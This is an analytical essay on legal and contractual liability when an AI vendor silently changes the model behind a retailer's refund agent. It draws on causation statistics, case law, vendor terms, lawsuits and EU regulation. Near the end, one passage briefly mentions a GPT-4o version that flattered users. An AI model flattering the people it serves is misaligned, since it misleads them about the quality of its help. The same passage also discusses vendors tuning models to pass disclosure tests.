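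The retailer must also estimate the relative risk from limited data. *Causality and Association* (2007) reports an argument that courts should therefore require the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval to exceed 2. If the retailer's 330 labelled cases showed three errors before the update and 13 after, the estimate would be 4.3, with an interval from about 1.2 to 15. That test would be large enough to detect the update, but proving by the stricter standard that the update doubled the risk would take roughly 1,000 cases for each version.

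### What a statistic proves about one refund

The strongest judicial doubts about this argument come from *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), in which the UK Supreme Court considered an office worker's death from mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. Asbestos in her employer's factory had raised her risk 18% above the risk from ordinary air. The trial judge dismissed the claim because an 18% increase fell far short of doubling the risk. The higher courts disagreed and applied a special rule for this disease, under which it is enough that an employer materially increased the risk.

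Laleng and Feeny (2021) note in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence* that the judges' comments on doubling were not needed for that result and do not bind other courts. Lord Phillips accepted the logic of the argument, but called a relative risk only just above 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding about the actual cause. He saw no objection in principle to using statistics to show that one of several alternative causes was more than twice as likely as all the others together. The update would pass that test, at 3.6 errors to 1.2. But according to the official summary (The National Archives, 2011), epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for finding causation.

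Lord Phillips also discussed a town with three blue cabs and one yellow cab, where a cab runs someone down and nobody sees its colour. The chance that it was blue is 75%, the same as the chance that the update caused a given error, but few people would make the blue cab company pay on that basis. The number of cabs gives no information about the accident. He thought each firm's accident record and its care in hiring drivers mattered much more.

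The retailer's figure is better evidence than the number of cabs, because it comes from the agent's own errors and so resembles an accident record. But it is the same for every missed error that week, including the quarter that would have happened anyway. If a court accepted it every time, the vendor would pay for all 4.8 missed errors a day, although it caused only 3.6. If an update instead raised missed errors from 1.2 to 2.0 a day, the vendor would pay nothing, although the update caused 40% of the errors.

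A deeper objection is that a probability is not a fact about what happened. Lord Rodger stressed that each victim's illness had a definite cause, even if medicine could not identify it. It is harder to say that an output had a definite cause when the model chooses tokens partly at random. There may be no fact about what the old version would have written to the coat customer, only about how often it would have made the mistake. Dawid and colleagues raise the same doubt about counterfactual statements in general.

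These objections matter much less if the retailer is suing. Over 30 days the clerk lets through 144 wrong refunds, about 108 more than before the update. At €40 each, the extra loss is about €4,320. The retailer bore all of it, so it does not need to identify which refunds the update caused.

However, the retailer needs to say exactly what the vendor did wrong. If the fault was releasing a worse model, the comparison is with the old version, but if it was failing to give notice, the comparison is with the same update plus a notice. Suppose a notice would have made the clerk check more carefully and catch 80% of errors instead of 60%. The clerk would then have missed 2.4 errors a day instead of 4.8, so the chance that the lack of notice caused a particular missed error is 50%, just short of more likely than not. If the retailer would have ignored a notice, the lack of one caused none of the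 errors.

### Dividing the errors between the update and the review

So far the calculation has not counted the clerk as a contributor, but every error that got through required both a wrong proposal and the clerk's failure to catch it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a result among the contributors that produced it. The method adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each one the average change in the result when it joins.

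The two contributors, the update and the missed review, can be added in either order. The starting point is the old version with a perfect reviewer, where no errors get through. If the update comes first, it adds no errors, because a perfect reviewer catches all 12 wrong proposals, and the missed review then adds 4.8. If the missed review comes first, it adds 1.2 errors, and the update then adds 3.6.

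Update: (0 + 3.6) / 2 = 1.8

Missed review: (4.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 3.0

This calculation makes the review look worse than the update because it counts every miss against the clerk, even though no reviewer is perfect. If a reasonable reviewer catches 80% of errors, 0.6 a day would get through with the old version and nobody at fault. With the update and a reasonable reviewer, 2.4 would get through. The update therefore adds 1.8 if counted first and 3.6 if counted second, an average of 2.7. The missed review adds 0.6 if counted first and 2.4 if counted second, an average of 1.5.

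If 60% is reasonable, the clerk did everything required. The 1.2 errors that got through before the update were nobody's fault, and the other 3.6 were all caused by the update.

| Share a reasonable reviewer catches | Nobody's fault | Update | Missed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0 |

The rows differ only in the standard of care. The clerk and the model behave the same way in each, and the total is always 4.8 errors a day. For every ten percentage points added to the standard, another 0.75 errors a day are attributed to the review, and above 90% the review's share is larger than the update's.

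The vendor also has a standard to meet. If a reasonable vendor could have released a version that got 2% of refunds wrong, then with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, 2.4 missed errors a day would be nobody's fault, and only another 2.4 would count against the update. A vendor that knows nothing about refunds will say it could not have tested for them.

The "missed review" share may be the retailer's fault rather than the clerk's. If a clerk can catch 80% of errors with a shorter queue but only 60% at 300 proposals a day, the retailer's quota caused the shortfall, and the retailer is at fault for those 1.5 errors. The retailer also bears the errors that are nobody's fault, since it owes its customers their refunds.

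Giving both orders equal weight is a convention. The vendor would prefer the order in which a perfect reviewer makes its update harmless. The retailer would prefer to start with its real clerk, so that all 3.6 additional errors are attributed to the update. Courts don't have to use the average, and when they divide fault by percentage, they also consider how badly each party behaved.

### Degrees of responsibility

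*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a degree of responsibility that, unlike Shapley values, does not divide a fixed total. A factor's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

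If the old version would have paid the coat customer correctly, the update and the clerk's approval each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because a change in either would have prevented the mistake. If the old version would have made the same mistake, the update's degree is 0 and the approval's is still 1. If the vendor's new weights and a new instruction from the integrator were each enough to cause the error, each would have a degree of 1/2, because the other would have caused it anyway.

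This measure fits Baum and colleagues' view that several parties can each be fully answerable. It doesn't help much in dividing the bill for the harm, because the vendor and the clerk would each have a degree of 1 whether or not the clerk had been careful.

Chockler and Halpern add a separate measure, degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

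If a clerk approves a refund unread, believing that 1% of proposals are wrong, the clerk's degree of blame for a resulting error is 0.01. Someone who knew about the update would have put the risk at 4%, so their degree of blame would be 0.04. The formula doesn't specify whether to use what the clerk knew or what the clerk should have known. Chockler and Halpern point out that lawyers argue about this question.

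*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) later refined the underlying definition of cause to reflect people's tendency to pick out abnormal events as causes. That may help the clerk, because missing two wrong proposals in five is normal at this retailer and an undisclosed change to the model is abnormal.

### Whether the update excuses the approver

A clerk who isn't told that the model has changed lacks some of the knowledge that blame requires, but this excuses only mistakes that depended on the change. A useful test is whether the clerk's review would have been good enough if the model had stayed the same. If the clerk checked each proposal as carefully as the old error rate justified, the clerk is not to blame for the additional errors missed because of the update. If the screen showed two different names for the coat refund, the clerk should have refused it whichever version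 had prepared it.

A clerk who was already approving proposals without reading them has no such excuse for the habit. After the update, the clerk lets through four times as many errors. But the clerk's conduct is no worse than it was the week before, so the clerk probably doesn't deserve four times the blame, though an employer counting losses may disagree.

One objection is that people also change without warning. A colleague who gave good advice last month may give bad advice today, and we still expect those who receive it to use their judgement. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a system's behaviour dramatically, and that one system affects far more decisions than one person does. The refund desk is more like a case where a manager secretly replaces the experienced worker preparing refunds with a trainee and leaves the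 old name on the paperwork, and most people would excuse the reviewer for a while in that case.

The excuse weakens as evidence accumulates. The clerk rejects about four times as many proposals as before. An attentive clerk should notice this within a few days and tell someone.

### Whether the deployer should have fixed the version or watched for changes

The retailer could have asked its integrator to use a snapshot instead of an alias, which often takes little effort. If the update put new weights behind the alias, not fixing the version helped cause the harm, and the retailer or the integrator shares the fault. A snapshot would not have stopped a change to the routing or a safety classifier, and only the vendor's records can show which kind of change this was.

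A deployer may also have good reasons not to fix a version. The vendor may retire it, and an old version may lack improvements that would prevent other errors. A deployer that tested new versions promptly and moved to them deliberately would have a much better defence than one that chose an alias because it was the default.

Failing to monitor is harder to excuse. Without monitoring, the retailer could lose the full €4,320 before complaints reveal the problem. A manager who counts rejections would probably notice within two days and save about €4,000. Even if such a bad update came only once in ten years, counting would save €400 a year on average for a few minutes' work a week. Under the Hand formula, the retailer is negligent if it does not count rejections.

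The formula does not require every possible test. Running the 330 labelled cases each month would be worthwhile at $10 a run but not at $5,000. A retailer that should have been watching is at fault only for the errors that watching would have prevented, which excludes those in the first day or two because they would have happened anyway.

### Remedies for missing proof

The easiest remedy is to record more when each proposal is approved. Each entry in the approval log could include the model name requested, the name and any version code returned, the version of the integrator's software, and the full proposal. Vendors' version codes are unreliable, so the retailer should also store the agent's dated answers to a fixed set of test refunds. Those answers would show how the agent behaved the week before the harm, even if the old version was no longer available.

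Yao also calls for standard log formats and a documented chain of custody, so that a court can see who has held the records. According to the Observer article, companies are unlikely to agree on such a standard by themselves, because a record that traces each handoff also shows who is to blame. The article predicts that large buyers will demand the records, as airlines' insurers and customers did with aircraft maintenance.

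A court may order the vendor to disclose its records, but only if the vendor kept them. The retailer would want the list of changes made that night and the results of any tests before release. It could also ask the vendor to run the coat refund on the old version, if the vendor still has the weights. The vendor is likely to object that the material is a trade secret. Such a dispute would cost far more than €300, so disclosure is realistic mainly for a retailer suing over months of losses or for a large group of customers.

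When records are missing, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the records would have harmed the party that should have them. Yao would go further and treat inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design. This gives companies a strong reason to keep records, but a vendor that routinely deletes old versions may have had nothing to hide. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve evidence usually begins when a party can expect a lawsuit, and after a silent update, the victim may not know that the model changed until the old version is gone.

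A court could shift the burden of proof to the vendor without finding bad intent, and independently of any statutory presumption of defect. The retailer would first have to prove that the agent's behaviour changed and that the error was of a kind that became more common. The vendor would then have to show that the old version would have made the same mistake. A US appeals court took a similar approach to asbestos in *Menne v. Celotex* (1988), and Lord Rodger compared that approach with several others in *Sienkiewicz*. The rule is fairest to a vendor that could have kept the old version cheaply, and harsher on one that had to delete it for security or privacy reasons.

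English courts would probably be reluctant to go that far. They relaxed the rules for mesothelioma because science could not identify the source of the disease. Lord Hoffmann wrote in an earlier case that it makes no difference if proof is impossible merely because nobody examined the patient at the time. A vendor's failure to keep the old version looks more like a hospital's failure to examine a patient than like a limit of science.

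Courts can also hold several parties jointly liable when nobody can prove which of them caused a loss. Lord Phillips imagined four employers, each responsible for a quarter of a worker's exposure to asbestos. None is more likely than not to have caused the illness, but he thought it fair to hold all four liable. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords had limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year, because workers would have lost part of their compensation if some of their employers were insolvent.

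If liability for the coat refund were divided by share of risk, and only the update's contribution counted, the vendor would pay 75% of the loss. Joint liability would help a customer whose retailer had gone bankrupt, but most customers can already recover the refund from the retailer. A retailer that has paid its customers still has to prove its claim against the vendor, and if it has no record of how the old version behaved, it will probably bear the loss.

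## Who bears the risk of a model change under contracts and regulation

A retailer that cannot prove what the old version would have done might still recover its losses if a contract or a statute puts the risk of a change on the vendor. Contracts seldom do this. From 9 December 2026, European law will do it for some injuries, but it will not cover a company that has paid refunds to the wrong customers.

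### What vendors promise about changes

Business customers can expect clearer notice when their contract changes than when the model does. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms, its usage policy and several related documents. It has also promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Neither promise covers a retrained safety classifier or a new router.

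Google Cloud's general terms are somewhat broader. Google agrees to tell customers who have signed up for notices about a change that materially affects their use, and to give a year's warning before it discontinues a service. But that warning applies to whole services, and each model version has its own retirement date. OpenAI also announces retirement dates model by model.

Different sellers can offer the same model on different terms. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. By default, Microsoft's cloud applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic is not responsible for the third-party platforms that resell its models. An integrator that buys through a cloud company therefore also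 has to read that company's terms.

Consumers in the EU are better protected than businesses. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a trader may change an ongoing digital service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the trader must warn the consumer in advance and usually let them cancel without charge. The retailer, as a business, has these protections only if it negotiates them.

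### Responsibility, indemnities and caps

Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all inputs and all "Actions", which include what Claude does at the user's direction. Users also guarantee that directing Claude to act will not break the law, though Claude's behavior may change after they give that guarantee.

The business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 make the customer responsible for judging whether an output is accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. If the retailer or its integrator complained about a bad proposal, the vendor could cite these terms and answer that the refund clerk was supposed to catch it.

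One major provider has apparently gone further. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, the provider's updated "Commercial Terms" make the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. The provider is probably Anthropic, which uses that name for its business contract, whereas OpenAI calls its own a Services Agreement. The name is weak evidence, though, and a buyer should check the wording of the contract it is about to sign.

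Such a clause binds only the companies that agreed to it. The customer who lost €900 never signed the vendor's terms and can sue anyone the law allows. OpenAI's current agreement, in force since January 2026, likewise states that OpenAI and its customer "are not legal partners or agents", according to Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*. In the Workday case, the judge looked at what the employers had delegated to Workday. A court could do the same here, whatever the contract calls the relationship.

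Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do accept some risk by offering to defend paying business customers, subject to exceptions, against claims that the service or its output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. This indemnity might help if the refund agent copied a poem into an apology letter, but it would not help if the agent paid the wrong customer.

The standard terms also limit what a business customer can recover from the vendor, typically to the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the refund agent's model costs three cents per proposal. At 300 proposals a day and 220 working days a year, the fees come to €1,980. The vendor's update cost the retailer €4,320 in the first 30 days, so the cap would leave more than half of that loss uncovered even if the vendor admitted fault. The terms usually also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

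The retailer's contract is normally with the integrator, which caps its own liability. If the integrator agreed to cover the whole €4,320, it could recover only part of that from the vendor. An integrator with 100 similar retailers would face losses of €432,000 against fees of €198,000.

There is a reasonable argument for capping the vendor's liability for the ordinary errors of a model the customer has had a chance to test. A vendor that earns three cents from a proposal does not know whether it concerns a kettle or a house, and the deployer decides how much money the agent can move. The argument is much weaker when the vendor changes the model and only the vendor knows about it.

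Some national laws restrict such clauses even between businesses. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in standard terms, and German courts review standard terms even more strictly. However, these rules may be of little use if California law governs the contract.

### Clauses a buyer can ask for

A better contract would deal with notice, evidence and money separately, because each fails at a different point.

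| Clause | What the vendor would agree to do | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | Keep a named snapshot available for a stated period, such as a year | It can test before it switches |
| Broad change notice | Announce changes to routing, classifiers, system prompts and reasoning effort as well as weights, on the same day if the change is an urgent security fix | It can shorten the clerk's queue while it runs tests |
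| Overlap | Offer the old and new versions side by side for 60 days | It can run its 330 labelled cases on both |
| Records and replay | Log the configuration behind each answer and rerun disputed requests on the old version | It can investigate the coat refund |
| Testing | Allow tests, and the use of their results in a dispute | It avoids a benchmarking ban |
| Higher cap | Pay more than a year's fees if an undisclosed change caused the loss | It can recover the full €4,320 |

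The overlap matters because customers cannot assume that a newer version is better for their task. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites research by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations lost accuracy after an update. Panin, whose company sells hardware for running models locally, advises buyers to demand advance notice of changes to reasoning effort and routing, and to move sensitive work to models on their own hardware if a vendor refuses. A local copy prevents the vendor from changing the model silently, but the buyer then has to find and fix the model's security problems itself.

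A small retailer will rarely get any of these clauses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) took effect as soon as a customer clicked to accept them or used the service, which leaves little room for negotiation. US federal agencies have a separate version of these terms, sold through the reseller Carahsoft. Agencies spend a lot, and the law also limits what they may sign, such as open-ended promises to cover a supplier's losses. Those legal limits put them in a stronger position than a buyer that merely dislikes a clause.

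The integrator has more leverage than any one of its customers because it buys for all of them. The most practical step for the retailer is therefore to ask its integrator to use a snapshot, pass on every notice within a day, and keep the version details for each proposal. These measures take the integrator little effort and don't need the vendor's agreement. However, the integrator can only pass on notice of changes to the vendor's routing or classifiers if the vendor discloses them.

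### The suit over degraded Claude service

Isabelo Pascual is suing Anthropic in the federal court for Northern California, alleging that Claude subscriptions got worse while the price stayed the same. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) summarises the complaint, which he brought on behalf of people who bought subscriptions directly between 4 March and 6 May 2026. It combines two grievances. On 26 March Anthropic began counting weekday peak-hour use faster towards the limit on each five-hour session. In the same weeks, Claude Code had the faults in reasoning and memory that Anthropic later acknowledged. Anthropic reset the limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the peak-hour rule, but according to the suit it refunded nobody for the earlier period.

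In July, Varona (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 on a proposed class action with the same two complaints: reduced access and "backend decisions" that lowered quality. By November, according to Panin, there was a consolidated case called *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, No. 3:26-cv-07699-RFL. Pascual's complaint has the same court and dates and is presumably part of it. The "RFL" in the number stands for Judge Rita F. Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case. Panin's opinion column is a weak source for the case's name and number, though Law360 supports the substance of the claims. In mid-November he described Anthropic as still defending the suit and mentioned no ruling.

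In April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted changing Claude Code's default level of reasoning but denied doing so because it was short of computing power or wanted to save some for its Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A subscriber claiming breach of contract would not need to prove a motive, so Anthropic's defence in court may differ from what it told the press. The subscriber would need to identify a promise that Anthropic broke. A monthly plan promises access to a service, but it is much harder to show that it promises a particular quality of reasoning.

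Unlike the refund customer, the subscribers can claim that they overpaid without tracing any particular bad answer to a particular change. But each subscriber's loss is small, so such claims depend on a class action. A subscriber on the $200 plan paid about $400 over the two months, so if the faults made the service worth 10% less, the loss is about $40. Even winning such a claim in full would not compensate a subscriber for a faulty program they accepted from the weakened agent.

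A separate suit against Anthropic concerns how it advertised usage limits. Karl Kahn, who had upgraded twice to reach the most expensive plan, filed *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* on 14 June 2026. NDTV reports that Kahn and a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, object to Anthropic advertising that its Max plans gave "5x or 20x more usage" than the cheaper Pro plan. The multiples applied to each five-hour session, but the weekly caps did not rise by the same multiples. Anthropic replied that reasonable consumers would understand the figures to mean usage per session and that its website explained the limits.

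On 6 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed some of the claims against Anthropic but let claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract proceed, according to Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*. The plaintiffs may rewrite the dismissed claims. Tse found Anthropic's explanations too far from its main sales pages to end the case at this stage. The Kahn plaintiffs say the plan was never what the advertisement promised, whereas the degradation plaintiffs say the service changed after they bought it. The ruling could still matter to vendors that disclose model changes only in a changelog, because it suggests a court may ask whether customers were likely to see the disclosure.

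### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software used over the internet. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The maker of a component, such as a model inside an agent, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.

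In a hypothetical case, a vendor updates the model behind an online pharmacy's agent without notice. The agent then proposes ten times the right dose, a pharmacist approves it, and the patient falls ill.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which a vendor has as long as it hosts the model. A vendor can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, so never changing the model does not protect it from liability.

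The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume the product defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A tenfold dose might well count as an obvious malfunction.

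The case is harder if the vendor deleted the old version, because the order covers only evidence the vendor has. The patient could then rely on another rule, which helps claimants for whom technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the patient shows that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, the court presumes it, and the vendor may try to rebut the presumption. The patient does not need to know in advance that the vendor changed anything. This rule comes close to the shift in the burden of proof that English courts would probably hesitate to adopt on their own.

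The pharmacist's approval does not reduce what the vendor or integrator owes the patient, because under the directive a company's liability stays the same even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. The company that pays may be able to recover some of the money from the pharmacy under national law. A company also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract, so a "solely responsible" clause would have no effect on the patient's claim.

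The directive does not help the refund customers. Only individuals and those who take over their rights, such as their insurers, can claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and damage to data not used for work at all. It does not cover purely financial loss such as the laptop customer's. That customer's claim and the retailer's still depend on contract and national law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made fault easier to prove in a wider range of AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

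An unannounced change could also cause a dispute about which rules apply. A model that went on sale in November 2026 falls under the old directive, but if the vendor substantially modified it in January 2027, it would count as a new product and fall under the new one. A patient harmed that spring would need to know when the vendor changed the model and by how much.

### Article 25 and the Code of Practice

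Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer used its refund agent to decide which private customers could pay by instalments, it might be assessing their creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. If so, the retailer would take over the provider's duties once they begin to apply in December 2027, and the original provider would generally have to give it the necessary information and technical access.

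A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must reassess the system. The definition covers changes in a system's behaviour as well as new training, so it is broader than a test based only on changes to the model's weights.

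Article 25 mainly covers companies that alter a system someone else supplied, whereas in a silent update the supplier makes the change. If a vendor changes the model beneath an integrator's high-risk product, the integrator is still the provider and may unknowingly stop complying. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. A duty to announce model changes would fit in this agreement, but the Act does not expressly require one.

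The models behind most agents are general-purpose models, which have separate rules. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Abraham and Bucknall object that such a threshold misses many changes outside the weights, such as a new system prompt. Under the guidelines, an original vendor's update to its own model counts as a later stage of the same model, so the vendor's existing duties continue.

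The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way for vendors to show that they meet those duties. Meta declined to sign it. Vendors that sign agree to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Those with the most capable models must also reconsider their safety assessment after a material change, including one that comes from new tools or more computation per answer, and send the resulting reports to the EU's AI Office. An integrator can obtain some of the documentation, but the Code does not give the refund clerk's employer a right to notice on the day a model changes.

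The Future Society argues in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that oversight should depend on what an update does. An update that adds capabilities or features would need a full risk assessment, while a minor improvement would need a simpler one or none. In support, the organisation cites the Code's treatment of "safely derived models", which lets a vendor reuse earlier safety work for a model derived from one it has already assessed. By analogy, an update that adds no capabilities and weakens no safeguards should not have to be assessed from scratch.

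Its analysis of 143 changelogs from five developers, covering October 2023 to January 2025, classified 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and only 4.8% as focused on safety. The first category includes wider distribution, such as releasing an iPhone app, so it is easy to read too much into the 61.1%. Changelogs also omit silent updates by definition. The harder problem for the proposal is that somebody has to classify an update before testing it fully, and that classification can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, expected the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to be a subtle change.

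### Planned changes in medicine and banking

Medical device regulators can approve changes before the maker knows exactly what they will be. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, and the risks. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. For example, a company might retrain its scan-reading program on images from new machines, as long as the program still finds 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned in its original assessment do not count as substantial.

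This works because the device has a defined purpose and the maker controls its updates. The vendor of a general-purpose model cannot set pass marks for uses as different as refunds, drug doses and computer code. The integrator can set them for its own product, but it cannot promise to follow a plan if the vendor may change the model at any time. A device maker using a hosted model would need a fixed version or its own copy, and a test that each new version must pass before the maker switches to it.

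Bank supervisors have put most of the work of managing a vendor's model on the bank that buys it. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to test the models they bought as well as the ones they built. Banks were expected to obtain the vendor's test results, check the model on their own customers, monitor it, and plan for the vendor withdrawing it. US supervisors replaced that guidance in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI, although their general guidance on managing suppliers still applies. Since May 2024, the Bank of England has also expected large banks to hold bought models to the same standards as their own.

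The EU goes further by prescribing what the contract must contain. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a financial firm's contract for a critical technology service must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier and a period in which to move to another one. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. Vendors must accept these terms to sell to any bank, even a small one.

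Whether DORA covers a silent update depends on how the contract defines the agreed level of service. If the contract promises only that the model will be available 99.9% of the time, an update that quadruples the error rate does not breach that promise. If it also sets a maximum error rate on the bank's own test cases, the vendor has to report a change that could push errors above that limit. The retailer could use the same wording in its contract, but no law requires a vendor to accept it.

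### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with triggers that each lead to a specific duty. They cite Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires vendors of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again under Article 55 and possibly reconsider who counts as the provider under Article 25 |
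| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts, or in how reliably the model follows a required format | Update the documentation under the Code of Practice |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer, or the software that splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

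The numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A low threshold would produce constant paperwork, while a high one could miss the refund agent's update. A rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 4% might not change the score on a general benchmark, because few benchmarks include cases where two customers share a surname.

Vendors could also optimise for the tests. Once a vendor knows which prompts determine whether it must disclose a change, it can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model's other behaviour changes. A vendor could do this without meaning to deceive, since engineers naturally fix the failures they measure. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders prompts that the vendor has not seen. They accept that this would only reduce the problem.

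The component trigger avoids that objection because it depends on what the vendor did, not on a score. It would have required notice of the three changes to Claude Code, provided Anthropic knew it had made them. Vendors cannot announce bugs they have not noticed, so accidental changes still need a drift test. Notices could also become too frequent to read. The GPT-4o snapshot returned 129 system fingerprints in two months, an average of about two a day. If each had produced a notice, the retailer would soon have stopped reading them closely. Vendors could group routine changes into a weekly list and send an immediate notice only when a drift test also showed a shift.

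Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist the triggers because of the costs, the audits and the reduced freedom to adjust a service quickly. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for disclosing changes. Vendors usually change hosted models far more often than those industries change their products, which is a reason to keep the component notices short.

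Outsiders would also need permission to check what vendors disclose. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause against building competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the vendor and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude a retailer that tests its own refund agent to avoid losing money, even though its private set of labelled refunds is a test the vendor could not prepare for.

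## Competing proposals for dividing responsibility

Better disclosure would help the retailer catch a bad update sooner, but somebody would still have to bear the remaining losses. Lawmakers, campaigners and scholars disagree about who that should be. Some focus mainly on who compensates the victim and others on who is accountable inside the company, so several of their views are compatible.

### The deployer answers for everything its agents do

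Many business lawyers already treat this as the law. Dickinson Wright sums up the court decisions as "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". Vendors' standard terms also tend to place responsibility on the user, and some software executives agree.

The argument is largely practical. A customer seeking a refund knows the retailer and has probably never heard of the vendor. The retailer also chose to use an agent, earns money from it and can switch it off. If the retailer always pays, it gains nothing by blaming the software or the clerk.

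The RISE Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, proposes a milder version. According to VentureBeat, doctors and lawyers would remain liable to their clients for AI output they failed to check, while developers would be protected from lawsuits if they published their system prompts and known failures. A developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly or did not update its documentation within 30 days of a version change. Thirty days is a long time for a customer with a faulty agent, since the refund retailer would have lost €4,320 by then. The bill would not protect the retailer's vendor anyway, because approving refunds is not a licensed profession.

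A rule that makes the deployer answer for everything also makes it pay for model changes it could neither see nor prevent. Defenders reply that the deployer can negotiate a better contract, choose another vendor or buy insurance, but a small retailer has little bargaining power. The rule therefore works well for deciding what a retailer owes its customers, but poorly for deciding who should ultimately bear the loss.

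### A named person owns each workflow

British banks, for example, have had to name a senior manager responsible for each important area since 2016, and regulators can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a failure there. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built and run by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly.

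The case resembles the refund example, because the fault lay partly in a system run by another company and the regulator asked what the manager had done about that risk. Thompson makes a similar argument for naming overseers in advance, which is that when everybody in a department shares a duty, each person can assume someone else is doing it. A head of refunds who knows she will have to explain an undetected update has a reason to ask the integrator which model version it uses.

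Some politicians want to apply the idea to vendors too. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and also its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

Naming an owner may only create another scapegoat. If the head of refunds cannot shorten the queue or change the agent's settings, she is in the same position as the clerk. British regulators judge managers by whether they took reasonable steps, so a bad outcome alone is not enough to penalise them. That protects an owner who asked for monitoring and was refused the money, provided she kept a record of the request. But a fine on a manager does not compensate anybody, and in TSB's case the bank itself compensated customers.

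### Responsibility follows control

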